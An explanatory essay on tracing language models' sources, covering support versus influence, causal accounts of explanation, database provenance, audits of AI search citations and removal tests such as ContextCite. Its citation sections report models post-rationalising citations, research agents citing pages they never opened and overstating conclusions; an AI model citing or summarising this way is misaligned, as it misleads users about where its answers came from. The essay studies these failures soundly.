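# Provenance and Explanation: What Tracing a Language Model's Sources Reveals About Its Behaviour

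## What a source trace says and what an explanation must add

A source trace, or provenance, is a link from an output to a document that someone presents as its origin. For language models, the programs behind chatbots, the trace may be a citation under an answer, a passage in the training data that resembles the answer, or a ranking of the training documents that supposedly affected it most. Such a link sometimes shows why the model produced the answer, but often it establishes something else, such as that the answer is true.

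A language model takes a stretch of text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To write an answer, the software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. The computation consists of many simple arithmetic steps that use adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. During training, an algorithm runs the model over an enormous amount of text, the training data, and repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The trained model doesn't contain the documents themselves, so it can't look anything up in them. What it can still state from the weights alone is its parametric memory.

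The model's input consists of the user's question and whatever the operator's software adds. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system adds documents that look relevant to the input, and the model computes its answer from the question and documents together. So a fact can reach an answer through the weights or through the input, and very often both routes are available.

### Four questions about one sentence

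Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, a retrieval system supplies two web pages, and the model outputs "The capital of Germany is Berlin". We can ask at least four questions about that sentence.

| Question | What would answer it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Which document states it? | Any text that states or implies that Berlin is the capital | Read the document |
| Which supplied document changed it? | A page in the input without which the output would have differed | Run the model again without the page (a removal test) |
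| Which training data made the model able to produce it? | Training documents without which the model would behave differently | Train again without them (a retraining test), or estimate the result |
| Which computation produced it? | An account of the internal steps from input to output | Alter a step and see whether the output changes as the account predicts |

The first question is about support, the second and third are about influence, and the last is about mechanism. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) formally defines support and influence. It also notes that two research communities use the word "attribution" for both, which partly explains the confusion.

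Support is a relation between a span of output and a source. It can be strict (the source contains the same words), looser (the span paraphrases the source) or looser still (the span follows logically from the source). The definition doesn't involve the model, so the same documents would support the sentence about Berlin if a different model had produced it. A page that somebody writes next week could support it too. Worledge and colleagues write that finding such a page "does little to explain why the model generated such an output".

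To measure the influence of a training document, one compares the actual model with a counterfactual one trained on everything except that document. One can compare the loss, which falls as the model gives the output a higher probability, or the meaning of the output. In an example from Worledge and colleagues, the model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If the counterfactual model answers "3,475,000 meters", the document made no difference to the content. If it answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", the document did make a difference, because the original claim doesn't follow from that answer. The two measures can disagree. Deleting a document might lower the probability of "Berlin" from 99% to 97% without changing the sentence. Worledge and colleagues define influence only for training documents, but the same comparison works for a page in the input if one reruns the model without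 that page instead of retraining it.

Support and influence do not imply each other. A page written next week could support the sentence but could not have influenced it. Conversely, methods that score training documents by influence sometimes flag documents whose content is unrelated to the output.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses "mechanism" to mean the causal chain from a cause to its effect. Researchers look for links in this chain using activation patching. For example, they run the model on "The managers", where the next word should be "are", and record the value of one internal component. Then they run it on "The manager", set the component to the recorded value, and measure how far the output moves from "is" towards "are". Components that matter together for one part of a computation form a circuit.

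A removal test does not provide such a chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the similar example of a randomised trial, which can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how it works.

### What would have changed the answer

The philosopher James Woodward's influential interventionist account offers one way to decide whether any of this explains the output. On this account, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is an experimental manipulation that affects E only through C. An explanation then needs a generalisation, E = f(C), that continues to hold under such interventions, and the actual value of C, from which the actual result follows. The generalisation also gives E for other values of C, so we can use the explanation to answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different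 questions".

The requirement rules out many statements that sound like explanations. A man who takes birth control pills never gets pregnant, but the pills do not explain this, because he would not get pregnant without them either. Similarly, if the model would have written "Berlin" without the page it cites, citing that page does not explain why it wrote "Berlin".

An explanation also depends on which alternative we have in mind. In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis asks why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, and answers that Monash University invited him. He also likes places with good friends and plenty of trains. That liking was a cause of the trip, but it would have been a cause of the other trips too, so it does not explain why he went to Melbourne instead. Suppose that one of the two pages in the Berlin example is a current encyclopedia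 entry and the other is an old yearbook that gives Bonn, the seat of the West German government, as the capital. The encyclopedia entry may well explain why the output is "Berlin" rather than "Bonn", but not why it is a full sentence rather than one word, which an instruction elsewhere in the input might explain. The claim that a page influenced the answer is therefore incomplete until we specify what the answer would otherwise have been.

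Relationships also differ in how widely they hold. Woodward (1997) calls a relationship invariant when it remains stable while various other things change. Hooke's law, which relates the force of a spring to its extension, holds until the spring breaks. An answer's dependence on a page may be far more fragile. It might hold for one wording of the question and vanish when the user rephrases it. The dependence would then explain that one output but reveal little about the next.

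### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

A source that supports an answer makes a convincing explanation of it, but a convincing explanation can be wrong about how the model reached the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its result. In the paper's example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasoning the program never used.

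An explanation can also be useful without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the input words that supposedly led to the model's answer. When the answer is right, it highlights random content words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. People who work with this system get better results because they learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though none of the highlights reflect what the model did.

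From this they conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. This applies directly to citations. A reader who opens the cited page and finds Berlin there has usefully checked that the page supports the answer, but not that the citation is faithful in the stronger sense, which also requires that the answer depended on the page.

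Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness is unattainable because an explanation simplifies the process it describes, and so will depart from it somewhere. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure this. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers rely on indirect tests with differing assumptions and their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

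The most natural test is erasure, which deletes what the explanation ranks as important and checks whether the result changes. It works well if each part of the input contributes independently, but two documents that state the same fact don't contribute independently.

### Two pages, one fact

Suppose there is no yearbook, both supplied pages, A and B, state that Berlin is the capital, and the model's parametric memory is so poor that it can answer only from its input. The model outputs "Berlin" when it has either page or both, and fails only when both are missing. A test that removes one page at a time therefore finds no influence from either page, even though the answer could only have come from them.

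This is overdetermination, in which two or more causes are each enough for the result, so removing any one of them changes nothing. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Lewis's definition of causal dependence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) presents it, requires that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, so the bottle's breaking depends causally on neither throw. Lewis thought that such symmetrical cases make poor tests of a theory because people have no clear judgement about them.

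They do agree about a related case called preemption. Two assassins, A and B, aim at a dictator. A fires, and B, seeing this, holds back. A killed the dictator, although B would have done so otherwise. Similarly, the model's computation may draw on both pages, or it might draw on page A and turn to page B only if page A were missing. All four runs come out the same in either case. No combination of removals can distinguish these possibilities by the answer alone, so one has to look at what happens between input and output.

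If the model has its normal memory again, its weights are a third sufficient cause of the answer "Berlin", so removing both pages doesn't change the answer. The weights presumably reflect thousands of training documents that mention the German capital, and deleting one of them would hardly matter. A null result from a removal test is therefore weak evidence that a source played no part.

One can test sets of documents instead of single ones, but the number of sets doubles with each document, and twenty pages allow more than a million combinations. Mueller suggests a supplement that needs less computation, meant for a model's internal components but also applicable to documents. Besides removing a candidate cause where it is present, one also inserts it where it is absent and checks whether the effect appears. This finds causes that are sufficient but not necessary. However, Mueller points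 out that causes inside a network often add up, each contributing a measurable amount, and that as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated strictly simultaneous overdetermination among the components of a large language model. A page's contribution may therefore be measurable in the answer's probability even when the wording stays the same.

Following a chain link by link can mislead, because each link can depend on the one before it without the last depending on the first. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would have survived without the boulder. Similarly, page A might switch the model from recalling the capital to copying it from the input. The answer then depends on the copying, which depends on the page, but without the page the model would have recalled "Berlin" anyway.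 Mueller expects that dependence in neural networks will generally fail to carry through a chain in this way, except where everything passes through a single bottleneck.

### When the program is readable

In databases, a source trace can explain a result fully. A database query is a program that selects and combines rows from tables. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced whether a result exists, and where-provenance is the location the query extracted it from. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) adds how-provenance, which records how the source rows were combined.

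Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009) use a small travel portal as an example in *Provenance in Databases*. The relevant rows follow; three others, omitted here, list trips by cable car, bus and train.

| Row | Table | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | Agencies | BayTours, San Francisco, 415-1200 |
| t2 | Agencies | HarborCruz, Santa Cruz, 831-3000 |
| t5 | Tours | BayTours, Santa Cruz, boat, $250 |
| t6 | Tours | BayTours, Monterey, boat, $400 |
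| t7 | Tours | HarborCruz, Monterey, boat, $200 |

The query returns the name and phone number of every agency that offers a boat tour. It pairs each agency with the tours listed under its name, keeps the pairs with a boat tour, drops everything except name and phone number, and merges duplicates. One row of the result is "BayTours, 415-1200".

Where did the phone number come from? The query copied it from the phone column of t1. Why is the row there at all? Because of t1 and t5 together, or t1 and t6 together; either pair is enough. To say how, Green and colleagues write a multiplication sign for rows that the query used jointly and a plus sign for alternatives, which here gives

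t1·t5 + t1·t6.

BayTours has two boat tours, so its row is overdetermined, like the answer about Berlin, but here that does no harm. To evaluate the formula, we substitute 1 for each row that stays in the database and 0 for each deleted row. With no deletions, the formula equals 2, the number of separate derivations. Deleting t5 reduces it to 1, so BayTours remains in the result. Deleting both t5 and t6, or t1 alone, reduces it to 0, so BayTours disappears. We can therefore use the formula to work out the effect of any deletion without rerunning the query. Green and colleagues proved that this works for all queries built from a few basic operations, such as selecting, joining and merging.

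A plain list of sources doesn't show whether a result would survive if one of them were removed. In another example from Green and colleagues, two result rows depend on the same two source rows, r and s. The formula for one is 2r² + rs and for the other 2s² + rs. If r is wrong and someone deletes it, the first result disappears and the second remains. Someone who had only the list "r, s" could not tell the two results apart, and the sources under a chatbot's answer are this kind of list.

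A detailed source trace requires being able to read the query. Cheney and colleagues demonstrate this by changing one word in a query so that it takes the agency's name from the tours table instead of the agencies table. The two versions return identical results on every possible database, yet in one the name "HarborCruz" comes from t2 and in the other from t7. Comparing inputs with outputs would never reveal which, because the difference is in the query itself. Missier and Torlone (2024), in *From why-provenance to why+provenance*, make the general point that why- and how-provenance depend on the precise meaning of the query's operators. When an arbitrary black box transforms the data, provenance can show roughly only that one dataset came from another.

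Someone who has a neural network's weights can inspect everything in it, down to every multiplication behind the word "Berlin". Mueller calls networks complete causal graphs. They are still black boxes in the sense that we lack a description of what they do on the level of "match the names, keep the boats".

*From XAI to XEE*, by Missier, Torlone and colleagues (2025), combines a program people can read, a data-preparation script, with one they can't, a small neural network. They trained the network to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic, then used a scoring method to find the training records that most influenced its prediction for a girl of 14. The method returned three: a female passenger whose age was missing from the data, a woman of 54 and a boy of 3. A second tool traced the first of these records back through the script and showed, step by step, how the script had filled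 in the missing age and recoded the categories. They call the combination an "end-to-end" explanation. The part that covers the script does explain how the record was prepared, but they leave out of scope why the network's prediction should depend on these three people, apart from a guess that age or sex made them similar to the girl.

### Causal history as explanation

There is a serious argument that this asks too much. Lewis holds that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. The history of a car crash might include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, and further back, the driver's upbringing and the building of the road. One person can cite the tyre and another the drink without contradicting each other, because they are interested in different parts of that history. By this standard, whoever identifies a training document that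 influenced the answer about Berlin has explained something, even without a mechanism. Woodward's framework is nearly as permissive here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, many true claims about single cases count as explanatory in this framework, provided they answer a what-if question.

This seems right, and it means that influence should not count as a second-rate substitute for explanation. But the same reasoning does not apply to support, because a page that merely agrees with the answer is not part of the answer's history, even if that history is defined broadly.

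Lewis's view also allows for explanations that are true but useless. Among the defects he lists are giving correct but thin information and giving information that addresses the wrong question, which won't satisfy the person who asked, however much of it there is. An older distinction, from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, helps to sort the questions. It separates tracing the events that led up to something from describing the internal mechanism that accounts for its nature. "Why can this model name the German capital at all?" is mostly a request for the first, and training documents are a good answer to it. But suppose the only page in the input were the old yearbook with Bonn in it, the model still wrote "Berlin", and someone asked why it did not write "Bonn". The training documents are in the history of that answer, but they would also have been in the history of "Bonn", since the same weights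 would have done the copying. The two histories differ in how the computation handled the conflict between the page and the weights.

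## How models attach citations, and whether they used the source cited

Most people see source traces as citations in a chatbot's answer or in the summary above search engine results. A citation looks like a footnote in a book, so it suggests that someone read the page before writing the sentence, but language models sometimes write the sentence first and look up the page afterwards.

### Three ways to make a citation

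*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to attach citations to a model's answer. In generate-then-retrieve, the model answers from its parametric memory, and a search system then looks for pages that agree with the answer. In retrieve-then-generate, the model answers from retrieved documents, as in ordinary RAG, but writes no citations. A second, independent search finds the pages to cite. In the third procedure, the model receives numbered documents and an instruction to cite them, and it writes the answer and the citations together. It generates a marker such as "[1]" in the same way as the words before it.

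Two of the procedures add citations after the answer is written, and Wallat and colleagues call these citations unfaithful by design. In generate-then-retrieve, the cited page was not in the model's input, so it cannot have changed the answer from there. (The model may have met the page in training, but the search doesn't check that.) When a second search follows retrieve-then-generate, it may well return a page that the first search had already supplied, and that page may have shaped the answer. The citation would then be right by luck, because nothing in the second search depends on what the model did with its input. A citation can reflect what the model used only if the model writes it along with the answer, and even then it may not.

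Outsiders often can't tell which procedure a product follows. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) compares the search results that several services expose with the pages they cite. In the responses captured from the developer interfaces of Perplexity and Gemini, the two lists were identical, so readers can't use the citations to tell which of the pages found by the search influenced the answer. In ChatGPT's consumer interface, only 5 of the 604 cited addresses appeared among the 1,481 search results exposed. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT searched again after answering, since the interface may not expose everything that reached the model. Google says that its models identify more supporting pages while generating a response, which could mean that the pages inform what the model writes next or that they back up what it has already written.

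Research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report, can cite pages they never opened. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined the logs of two agents on 65 research questions. GPT Luna 5.6 had opened 95 of the 496 pages it cited (19%), and Claude Sonnet 5 had opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). Luna worked almost entirely from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. For most of its citations, then, the snippet was the text that could have influenced the report, while a reader who follows the link sees the whole page, including any qualifications further down.

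### What a faithful citation requires

Wallat and colleagues give a definition. Let *s* be a statement in the output, *A* the set of documents that the system retrieved for the model, and *a* the cited document. The citation is faithful if

- *a* belongs to *A*,
- *a* supports *s*, and
- *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the model also took the statement from that document. In their example, a model is asked for the German capital and given two documents. Document 1 states that the capital is Berlin, and document 2 praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes "Berlin" from document 1 and cites it, the citation is faithful. If it recalls "Berlin" from memory and then cites document 1 because that document agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which they call post-rationalisation.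 The model might also recall "Berlin" and cite document 2 because the word occurs there, which would be post-rationalised and wrong. A reader can catch that error by opening document 2, but can't tell the first two cases apart because the answers are identical. Wallat and colleagues think a model that answers from memory should either cite itself or leave the citation out.

A faithful citation requires more than that the source influenced the model. An old yearbook that names Bonn as Germany's capital might lead the model to write "Berlin, not Bonn", but citing the yearbook would still be unfaithful, because it contradicts the statement.

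The causal condition is the hard one to check. Wallat and colleagues concede that their definition is somewhat abstract, and they propose two tests that any faithful citation should pass:

1. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either make a different statement or arrive at the same one by another route, such as a different document or its memory.
2. If someone adds irrelevant documents, the citation should stay the same, provided that the answer does.

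The first test is difficult to fail because it allows for the model reaching the answer by another route. Suppose someone edits document 1 to say "Munich" and the model still writes "Berlin". Because of overdetermination, the output alone doesn't show whether the model had used document 1 before the edit. If the model now writes "Munich", the result is informative, and removal tests rely on the same idea. The second test is much easier to run because it needs only outputs. But it tacitly assumes that the extra text doesn't change how the model reaches the answer, an assumption that matters for the experiments below.

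### How often the cited page supports the sentence

Correctness is far easier to measure than faithfulness, and auditors have measured it often. Their results range from good to very poor, partly because the systems differ and partly because auditors differ in what they accept as support.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, have received the most attention. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and obtained 7,583 overviews. They split these into single claims and used a language model to compare 98,020 of the claims with the text of the pages each overview cited. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. This includes 7.0% that no cited page mentioned, 2.7% that a cited page contradicted, and 1.4% on which the cited pages conflicted with one another. One overview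 said Artemis II would orbit the Moon, although the page it cited said the craft would only loop around it. Xu and colleagues did not collect social media pages. If those pages supported every claim counted as unsupported in the overviews that cited them, the failure rate would fall to about 5.3%.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) found much worse results for 3,611 health questions that they submitted in September 2026. Their automatic checker rated 47.1% of the cited statements it could score as supported by the cited pages. The checker was stricter than human readers, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). When a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

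In Xu and colleagues' data, by contrast, 94.8% of health claims had support. The two audits used quite different queries, since trending searches tend to be short and the health questions averaged 44 words. They also used different checkers. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the overview, while Agnoli and colleagues compared each statement with the pages cited for it. A citation attached to the wrong sentence therefore counts as a failure only in Agnoli and colleagues' audit.

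Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports an analysis by the company Oumi for the New York Times that used an even stricter rule, comparing overviews with only the text fragments to which Google's citations link. Of 1,609 overviews on short factual questions, 91% gave the correct answer, but only 39% were correct and had support for every claim. For 158 questions, Oumi had results from both Gemini 2 and its successor, Gemini 3. Correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while overviews that were correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. Oumi makes the model that judged support, and Google objected that the questions were unlike real searches. But the same model judged both versions, so the finding that accuracy rose while support fell is harder to dismiss than the percentages themselves.

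Research agents do no better. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write reports with web search. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. More searching lowered the share of citations that supported the claim. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, that share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The absolute figures for support may be somewhat too low, because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it was not meant to cover.

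Other audits report similar or higher figures. *DeepTRACE* (2025) reports 40% to 80% for a mix of AI search engines and research agents, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes 78% to 94% from an earlier benchmark. The latter paper also notes that such benchmarks do not check for a separate failure, which is citing an address that does not exist.

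A yes-or-no verdict can also miss overstatement, when a page supports part of a claim but the whole claim goes further than the evidence. Singha Roy and colleagues scored the main conclusions of reports from seven systems on a scale from 1 (no overstatement) to 5. For every system and every set of questions, at least 22% of the conclusions scored 3 or more, which they regard as materially misleading. They then gave two of the agents the full text of the cited documents and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5.

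All of these audits compare an output with a page, so none of them measures whether the model used the page. Agnoli and colleagues come closest. They graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians and found no relationship between an overview's accuracy and the share of its statements that were supported (a rank correlation of 0.01). Overviews without any sources did about as well as those with sources. The researchers offer three explanations, which may all be partly true. The web pages may be outdated or out of line with medical consensus, Gemini may rely more on its weights than on the pages, or the system may write the answer first and then look for pages that match. They note that choosing between these explanations would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without retrieval.

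### The planting probe

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation more directly, with an experiment based on their second test. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained specifically to answer from documents with citations. It follows the third procedure, the one with some chance of being faithful. But Cohere's template has the model predict which documents are relevant and which it should cite, then write an answer without citations, then write one with them. The model therefore completes a draft before it writes the first citation marker.

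The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real user queries that Wikipedia pages answer. For each question a search system supplied five short Wikipedia passages. The probe then had three steps:

1. The model answers the question and cites passages.
2. The researchers take a phrase that carries a citation, usually two to four word fragments long, such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a different passage.
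3. The model answers again with the doctored passage in its input, and the researchers check whether it now cites that passage for the phrase.

A passage on another topic that happens to end in "Emperor penguin" contains no information about which penguin is the biggest, so a model that cites passages for their content should not cite it.

How often Command R+ cited a passage containing the planted phrase depended heavily on the passage. When the researchers planted the phrase in a random document and added it to the input, the model cited that document in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The figure was 57% for passages that the model had judged relevant but had not cited, and 55% for passages that it had cited for some other part of its answer. Wallat and colleagues conclude that post-rationalisation is probably common. The gap between 12% and 57% also suggests that citation depends on whether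 the passage is already on topic, as well as on the planted words.

The 57% is the rate at which the model cited a passage doctored to attract a citation. The paper's abstract presents it as the share of citations that lack faithfulness, which could be misread as a claim about ordinary answers. The figure also excludes many cases, because the model often worded its second answer differently and the researchers found the original phrase again only 63% to 70% of the time. With random documents, 936 of 1,344 cases remained. If we count the excluded cases as ones where the model did not cite the doctored passage, the 12% becomes 9% and the 57% drops to between 36% and 40%. Command R+ can also attach several citations to one phrase, so in some cases it may have cited the doctored passage alongside the original source rather than in place of it.

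### A control without planting

A further gap in the experiment is that it reports how often the model cites a doctored passage but not how often it would have cited that passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the probe with a control: the same input without the planted words. They define the attributable rate as the difference,

Attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | words not planted).

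Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is much smaller than Command R+. The researchers gave it five passages and told it to use only those passages and to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They planted four consecutive words from a sentence of the model's answer, choosing the four with the most characters. After the second run, they found the sentence that shared the most words with the original and checked which passage it cited.

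In one case, Khan and Bhuyan asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited passage 1, from an article about Ledger that mentions the role. Passage 4 summarised the plot of a Batman television episode and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan then appended the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4 and ran the model again. It gave the same answer but cited passage 4, even though the Ledger article was still in the input.

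The table gives the attributable rates in percentage points. The first three datasets draw on Wikipedia and the fourth on other web text.

| Dataset | Words planted in a relevant passage the answer had not cited | In a passage from another question | In a passage cited for another sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 10.8 | 13.0 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 4.4 | 13.0 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 7.6 | 19.7 |
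| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 2.1 | 10.6 |

For relevant uncited passages, Khan and Bhuyan could predict a control rate of zero before running the control. Deleting the four words restores the original input, and their software always picks the most probable next word, so the model repeats its original answer, which did not cite the passage for that sentence. For passages from another question, they had to measure the rate, because the swap itself might cause a citation. Across all the models they tested, only 17 of 7,625 control runs cited the swapped-in passage.

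Passages that the answer already cites for another sentence show why the control is necessary. The experiment chose these passages because the original answer cited them, so the citation rate without planting is 100%. This selection explains the high raw rates, from 79% to 90%, under a looser rule that counts a success whenever the new answer cites the doctored passage anywhere. On Natural Questions, all 69 original answers cited the passage and 58 still did after the planting, which makes the attributable rate −15.9 points. Under the stricter rule, which looks only at the sentence that supplied the planted words, a real effect remains (the last column of the table), although only RAGTruth has enough questions to estimate it well.

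Wallat and colleagues describe looking for citations of the same phrase, which is closer to the strict rule, so we can't conclude that the 55% in the original experiment is an artefact too.

The two experiments used different models and differed in nearly everything about the scoring, so the gap between 14% and 57% doesn't show that the original experiment exaggerated the problem fourfold, or that models have improved. Command R+ marks the exact words that a citation covers, whereas Khan and Bhuyan had to choose words by a rule of thumb. They also kept the cases in which the planted words did not reappear, which the original analysis dropped. Perhaps most importantly, Qwen had to give exactly one citation per sentence, so it could cite the doctored passage only in place of the original passage. Neither experiment tested the much larger models behind current products.

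Khan and Bhuyan also asked whether training for correct answers makes citations more faithful. They tested three search agents (Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search) that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. The reward came mainly from an automatic check of the final answer. On Natural Questions, the agents' rates were 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%, against 14.0% for the original model. R-Search did significantly worse than the original model on RAGTruth (5.9% against 2.9%), and no other difference on any dataset was significant.

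This is not very surprising, since the reward was the same whichever passage the agent cited. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven points or more, but it could have missed a change of two or three. It also gave the agents a fixed set of passages, although they had been trained to run their own searches. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions in this format, so its results cover only the questions it answered.

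Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the probe in training and penalising the model whenever its citation follows the planted words. This might well make models harder to fool, but it is less clear that they would then cite the passages they had used, because the penalty depends only on where the model places the citation marker.

### Does a citation that moves mean the answer came from memory?

Wallat and colleagues describe post-rationalisation as a model answering from parametric memory and then citing whatever seems to match. The probe gives evidence about the matching, but no direct evidence about where the answer came from.

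Suppose passage 1 states that the mayor of an invented village is Ada Quist. No training document contains this, so the model can only get the name from its input. It answers "Ada Quist" and cites passage 1. If someone then adds the words "Ada Quist" to passage 4, which is about beekeeping, and the citation moves there, the probe would count this as post-rationalisation, even though the model cannot have recalled the name from memory. The probe can also make the opposite error. A model might answer "Berlin" entirely from memory, then compare the passages by meaning and cite the one that states the fact. Adding "Berlin" to an unrelated passage would not move the citation, so the model would pass the probe.

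A moving citation shows that surface overlap between the answer and a passage can determine where the marker goes. That is a serious defect, because readers take the marker to mean more than that. But it doesn't establish Khan and Bhuyan's claim that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions. The probe changes the input for the second answer and observes that answer's citation. The citation in the first answer, which a user would have seen, may have been faithful.

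Even the second citation is open to interpretation. Khan and Bhuyan write that the model cited a source it had not used when it switched its citation from the Ledger article to the Batman plot, but they did not test this. The model's sentence begins "Heath Ledger plays the", which matches the doctored passage, while the article used the past tense. If the model copied its wording from the doctored passage the second time, the new citation is partly accurate about where the words came from, though passage 4 remains a bad source. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem. Their test assumes that the inserted text doesn't change which passages the model uses, and confirming this would require examining the model's internal states. Khan and Bhuyan also suggest a simpler reading, that the model was following the instruction to answer from the passages, since one of them did contain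 the words. They have not checked by hand how often either reading applies.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, did look inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave it one document and a simple question, for example "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and "What is the capital of Uganda?". An instruction told the model to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. In a second run they replaced the document with an irrelevant one. They then used activation patching, copying internal values from one run into the other, to find the components that decide whether a citation marker follows the answer.

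The question is the same in both runs, but the model's internal state at the word "Uganda" in the question depends on whether the document also mentioned Uganda. Swapping that state between the runs could restore the citation or break it. The internal state at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected. One would expect that state to be central if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from there. They conclude that the decision to cite relies on a shallow check of whether the question and the document name the same thing.

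When the researchers amplified the relevant components by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out, with almost no effect on the accuracy of its answers. When they reduced the outputs of such components to 60%, 9 of 13 unwarranted citations disappeared, with a small loss of accuracy. These results give better evidence than the probe did that citing and answering are partly separate processes, at least in this model. But they come from a small model given one document and one sentence pattern. With several documents, amplifying the same components raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right ones only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

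Separate processes for answering and citing could still draw on the same document. The model might copy "Kampala" from the page and cite the page because of an unrelated check on "Uganda". Or it might recall "Kampala" and make the same check. van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced the answer, so their results are compatible with both. Removing the page or changing its text, then seeing what the model writes, would test more directly whether the answer depended on it.

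## Removing a source to see whether the answer depended on it

A removal test compares a model's behaviour with and without one piece of its input. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on the question with all its passages and save the answer.
2. Delete one passage and leave everything else in the input as it was.
3. Check whether the model still gives that answer.

There are two ways to do the third step. One is to have the model write a new answer several times, because most systems choose words partly at random. The other is to keep the original answer and compute how probable it is without the passage. This takes a single run and also detects changes too small to alter the wording.

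Leave-one-out applies the test to each source in turn, so it needs one run per source. That becomes slow when there are many small sources. In one set of test questions, the context for each question is a Wikipedia article, and checking every sentence in it takes an average of 166 runs.

### Deleting random subsets

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduced the number of runs by deleting many sources at once. Their method, also called ContextCite, splits the context into sources, usually sentences. It then draws a random subset in which each sentence has a 50% chance of staying, and computes the probability *p* of the original answer given only that subset. After repeating this, for example 32 times, it fits a linear model to the results:

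ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* was kept and 0 if it was removed, and the weight *w*ᵢ is the sentence's score. The left side is the log-odds of the answer, which suits a linear model better than the probability because log-odds have no upper or lower limit.

Ordinary regression needs at least as many runs as there are sentences. ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero. The number of runs it needs grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only logarithmically with the total number of sentences. In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from 98 sentences. With 32 runs, ContextCite identified two of them as mainly responsible, and the effect of deleting both was roughly the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone.

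The linear model usually predicts well. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested how well the weights rank the effects of deleting random subsets, and found rank correlations from 0.77 to 0.97 across three models and three datasets.

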